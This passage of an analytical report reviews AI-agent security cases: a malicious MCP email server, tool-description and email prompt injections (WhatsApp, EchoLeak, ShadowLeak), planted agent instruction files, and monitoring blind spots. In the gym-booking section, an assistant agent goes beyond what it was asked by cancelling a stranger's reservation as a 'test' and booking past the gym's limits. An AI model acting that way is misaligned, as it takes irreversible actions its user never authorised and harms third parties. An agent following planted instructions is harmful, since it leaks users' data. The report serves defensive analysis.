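Koi Security, which sells this kind of detection, discovered the change when its scanner flagged the new version. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September. That left little time for 15 good versions to slowly earn developers' trust, as Koi describes, so users may have relied mostly on the name.

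Nobody knows how much email the developer obtained. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day in total through the server. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in use, assumed each belonged to a separate organisation and guessed how much email each one sent. Paubox gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, some of which were probably earlier versions or automated copies. Koi doesn't name any organisation that lost email, so the number of victims could be far below 300.

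The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact. That stopped new installations, but existing copies kept running, and only organisations that knew where they had installed the package could remove it. Koi says MCP servers are missing from companies' inventories altogether, but it offers no figures.

By Koi's account, the added line of code was the only change, which makes it possible to work out what each practice would probably have found, although nobody has tested this:

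- A monitor reading the agent's trace would have found a normal call and a successful result, because the server added the extra recipient after the call.
- A stored hash of the tool's definition would still have matched.
- A comparison of the code in the two releases would have shown the added line, although a scanner looking for common weaknesses might have passed it. Email programs add recipients all the time.
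- The mail provider's logs would have contained the extra address, and Koi advises affected users to search them.

Pinning the version would have protected anyone who already had an earlier release, but not someone who first installed version 1.0.16. That person would have had to notice that Postmark wasn't the publisher.

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, April 2025) showed that an MCP server can do harm by changing only a tool's description. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for sending and reading WhatsApp messages and to a second server, which they controlled and which at first offered a harmless tool. After the user approved that tool, the second server replaced the tool's description with one containing instructions to the model. The agent then sent the user's message history to the researchers through the trusted WhatsApp tool.

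The user still had to approve the outgoing message, but it looked harmless because part of it was out of view in the approval window. The applications also didn't tell users when a tool's description changed, so the new description reached the model without the user's approval.

The agent never had to call the altered tool, so a list of its tool calls would have contained only a WhatsApp message. Invariant Labs observes that isolating the hostile server wouldn't have helped either, because the server influenced the agent through text alone.

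Comparing the new description with the approved one would almost certainly have revealed the change, though someone would still have had to read the new text. Invariant Labs' own scanner, mcp-scan, used to make this comparison.

The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. Invariant Labs, which promoted its own security product in the same post, doesn't report how many attempts it made, and the applications have changed since. The attack also required the user to install a hostile server. In a second experiment, which didn't require a hostile server, the researchers sent the user a single WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. They found this harder than attacking through a tool description.

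### Instruction files for programming agents

Programming agents also read instruction files, which are plain-text notes in a project folder about how the agent should work there. Google Cloud warns that such a file can be a security risk even if it contains no malicious code, because it influences which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts.

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a real attack that used one of these files. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how its monitoring software stopped a customer's agent from installing an npm package already known to be malicious, so no harmful code ran. The company traced the attempted installation to an instruction file in the customer's Downloads folder. The agent had followed the file as if the user had written it.

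Nobody could work out how the customer's file had got there. Forever Security proposes that a website placed it, and the title of the company's report presents this as something attackers are already doing. In laboratory tests, the company planted such files from a web page and took control of both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, but this shows only that the customer's file could have come from a website. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, David (2026), a security engineer who reviewed the report, also keeps the unexplained file separate from the company's tests.

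The figures on how many companies are exposed are also unclear. Forever Security reports in one passage that about half its customers run a programming agent inside the Downloads folder, but in another that half the companies it measured had employees running these agents, regardless of folder. It doesn't say how many companies it measured. A large company might count as exposed because of a single employee.

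The case is the clearest public example of runtime monitoring preventing harm from a planted instruction, although the only evidence comes from the company that sells the monitor. It also depended on earlier work by other researchers, who documented the campaign behind the malicious package after it had gone unnoticed for roughly two years. Before then, a monitor relying on a list of known packages would presumably have let the package through. Such a monitor also wouldn't have reacted if the file had asked the agent to do something less recognisable, such as sending a document to an outside address.

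An integration audit would probably not have helped, because the file wasn't a connected tool and no one had approved it. The firm would have had to treat any folder where an agent starts work as a source of instructions.

Other research shows that the danger can be hard to find in advance. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team, which gave Claude Code a software project with no obvious malicious content. The harmful code came from elsewhere while the agent was setting the project up, so a static audit of the project's files might well have found nothing. An earlier NVIDIA demonstration used a compromised software library to tamper with an agent's instruction file, although an attacker who controls such a library can already run some code on the machine.

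Genuine documentation can also lead an agent to install malicious code. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found documentation for AI agents on 120 web domains that referred to names nobody had registered. A criminal could register such a name and publish malicious code under it. The problem is similar to the one Li and Gao found with abandoned GitHub accounts, except that an agent may install the code without a person ever reading the page.

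### Assistants that outsiders could direct

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw they called EchoLeak, which could have turned Copilot into a confused deputy. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might read that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and release confidential information without the employee clicking on anything.

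This was a laboratory demonstration against a real commercial product. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Several safeguards failed together. One filter failed to detect the prompt injection in the email, and another missed some kinds of outgoing link. Copilot's list of approved web addresses included a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other sites. Approving the service was reasonable in itself, since it belonged to Microsoft, but it allowed data to be sent to those sites.

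A dependency map might easily have missed that path. Copilot couldn't send emails, so a reviewer filling in a table of capabilities would probably have written "no" under sending text outside. But the data would have left through the application that displayed Copilot's answers, so the map would have needed to cover how that application displayed text as well as Copilot's tools.

Even experts who knew the details disagreed about how severe the flaw was. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

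Reddy and Gujral write that the private report and early fix prevented harm. This is plausible, but the only evidence is that Microsoft knew of no attacks. They also argue, in hindsight, that keeping outside emails strictly apart from internal documents could have blocked the attack. That separation would make Copilot less useful to employees, who often want it to use both.

A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, shows why a customer's own records may be of little use in detecting a leak. Researchers connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to a Gmail account and sent the account an email with hidden instructions. The agent searched the inbox for sensitive data and sent it to an outside web address. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from the agent's own servers, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*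 explains, it might not appear in any record from the user's browser or the company's devices.

There is less public evidence of criminals using agents in this way. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn AI coding agents can be manipulated through hidden skill files* briefly mentions a 2026 compromise. Somebody reportedly used the title of a bug report to make an AI sorting bot expose an access token, which led to the publication of a compromised npm package.

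### A gym booking without an attacker

In August 2026 an agent caused harm without any attacker. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) describes an Australian man named Andrew who had asked his AI assistant, OpenClaw, to book gym classes. The agent soon told him it had found a way to book classes several weeks ahead, well beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could be moved to the top. The agent replied that it had tested this on the person in first place and removed them from the list.

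The agent could cancel another person's reservation because the booking system didn't check whose reservation a customer was cancelling. When Andrew asked the agent to restore the other person's place, it answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back," according to Information Age.

In this case, the booking system fit the description of a confused deputy better than the agent did. The system could cancel anyone's reservation, and it did so for a customer who had no right to request it. The agent had a valid account, so the system treated its request as normal.

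Accounts differ on what Andrew requested. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list, while Schneier on Security reports that he asked whether this was possible. Asking whether a move was possible wouldn't authorise any change, and even an instruction to move him up wouldn't clearly authorise removing a stranger.

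A notice on the case from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes the removal as an unintended way of achieving what the user had requested. This overstates what the removal achieved, because removing the person in first place would only have moved Andrew from fourth to third.

The Directorate attributes its facts to a report by ABC News and doesn't mention an investigation of its own. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. None of this means the story is wrong, but it would be more reliable if the gym's software supplier had published its logs.

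Andrew learned of the cancellation because the agent told him. If the agent had given shorter reports or hadn't mentioned its tests, he might not have known. The gym's logs may have shown only that a customer with a valid login had cancelled a booking.

Requiring a person's approval before each change would probably have prevented the harm, provided the request made clear whose booking it was. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Directorate recommends such approval, especially where an agent deals with outside services or other users. But Andrew was using an agent to avoid spending time on bookings, and could have switched the approvals off.

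The gym could have prevented the harm more reliably with an ordinary check on who owned each reservation. The Directorate now advises online services to expect agents to find such flaws quickly and in large numbers. A business that has never bought an agent could therefore have an outdated risk assessment because its customers have started using them.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, an approved identity, tool or service carried out the harmful action, and the system receiving the request had no reason to refuse it. The record that could have revealed the problem was often somewhere other than in the agent's trace. Some of the entries in the last column are inferences from how each attack worked:

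| Case | Type | Who noticed | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | Real compromise | The victims' suppliers, in Cloudflare's case | Salesforce's logs |
| postmark-mcp | Real malicious server | An outside security company | The server's code and the mail logs |
| Planted instruction file | Real attempt, blocked | A monitor on the user's machine | The agent's session and the file itself |
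| WhatsApp tool | Demonstration | The researchers who built it | The changed tool description |
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | The researchers who found it | Copilot's answer and the web requests it caused |
| Gym booking | Real harm, no attacker | The user, from the agent's reply | The agent's requests to the booking system |

A firm that monitored only its agent would have missed both the Drift and postmark-mcp incidents, the two cases in the table where outsiders took private data from real users. The attacker who used the Drift tokens never used the agent, so the agent's trace would have contained no record of the attack. In the postmark-mcp case, the trace would have contained an email that appeared to have been sent successfully.

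One attacker used stolen tokens and the other published a malicious package. Both methods are old, and neither required deceiving an AI model. In the demonstrations, by contrast, the researchers mostly succeeded by giving a model misleading text. From the public cases, we can't tell whether criminals still find the old methods easier or whether attacks that mislead a model are common but harder to notice.

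Limits on access would have reduced the damage in several of the cases, with or without monitoring. This too is hindsight, since it's easy to identify the permission that mattered once an attack has used it.

### The cases that nobody reports

An incident enters the public record only if someone notices it and decides to disclose it, so the attacks that monitoring is worst at detecting are the most likely to be missing from that record. If the procurement scenario happened exactly as the agencies describe it, with accurate logs and no alerts, it might never be reported.

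Security companies are also more likely to publish the attacks their own products caught. Suppose attackers target 100 companies. Monitors stop ten of the attacks, and the vendors publish all ten. The other 90 succeed, but only ten of those victims notice, and five of them go public. Monitoring would then have worked in two-thirds of the 15 published cases, but in only a tenth of all the attacks.

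Published reports are also biased in the other direction, because firms have little reason to announce that a monitor blocked a suspicious email or that an audit rejected a bad server before anyone installed it. The number of published failures therefore can't show how often the practices fail.

The victims who publish accounts of an attack are also unusual. Cloudflare had customers to warn and security staff who could reconstruct the attack from leftover logs. Many of the roughly 700 other organisations may have had neither the logs nor the staff. An account as detailed as Cloudflare's is most likely to come from a company that already keeps good records, so readers can learn little from it about how a small property firm would have coped.

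The demonstrations have a different bias, because researchers choose the product and the attack, and usually publish the combinations that work. A demonstration can prove that a safeguard fails in at least one set-up, which is often enough to justify fixing it. But a firm can't use demonstrations to estimate how likely an attack is. It also can't treat a growing number of reports as proof that attacks are becoming more common, because more people are now looking for them.
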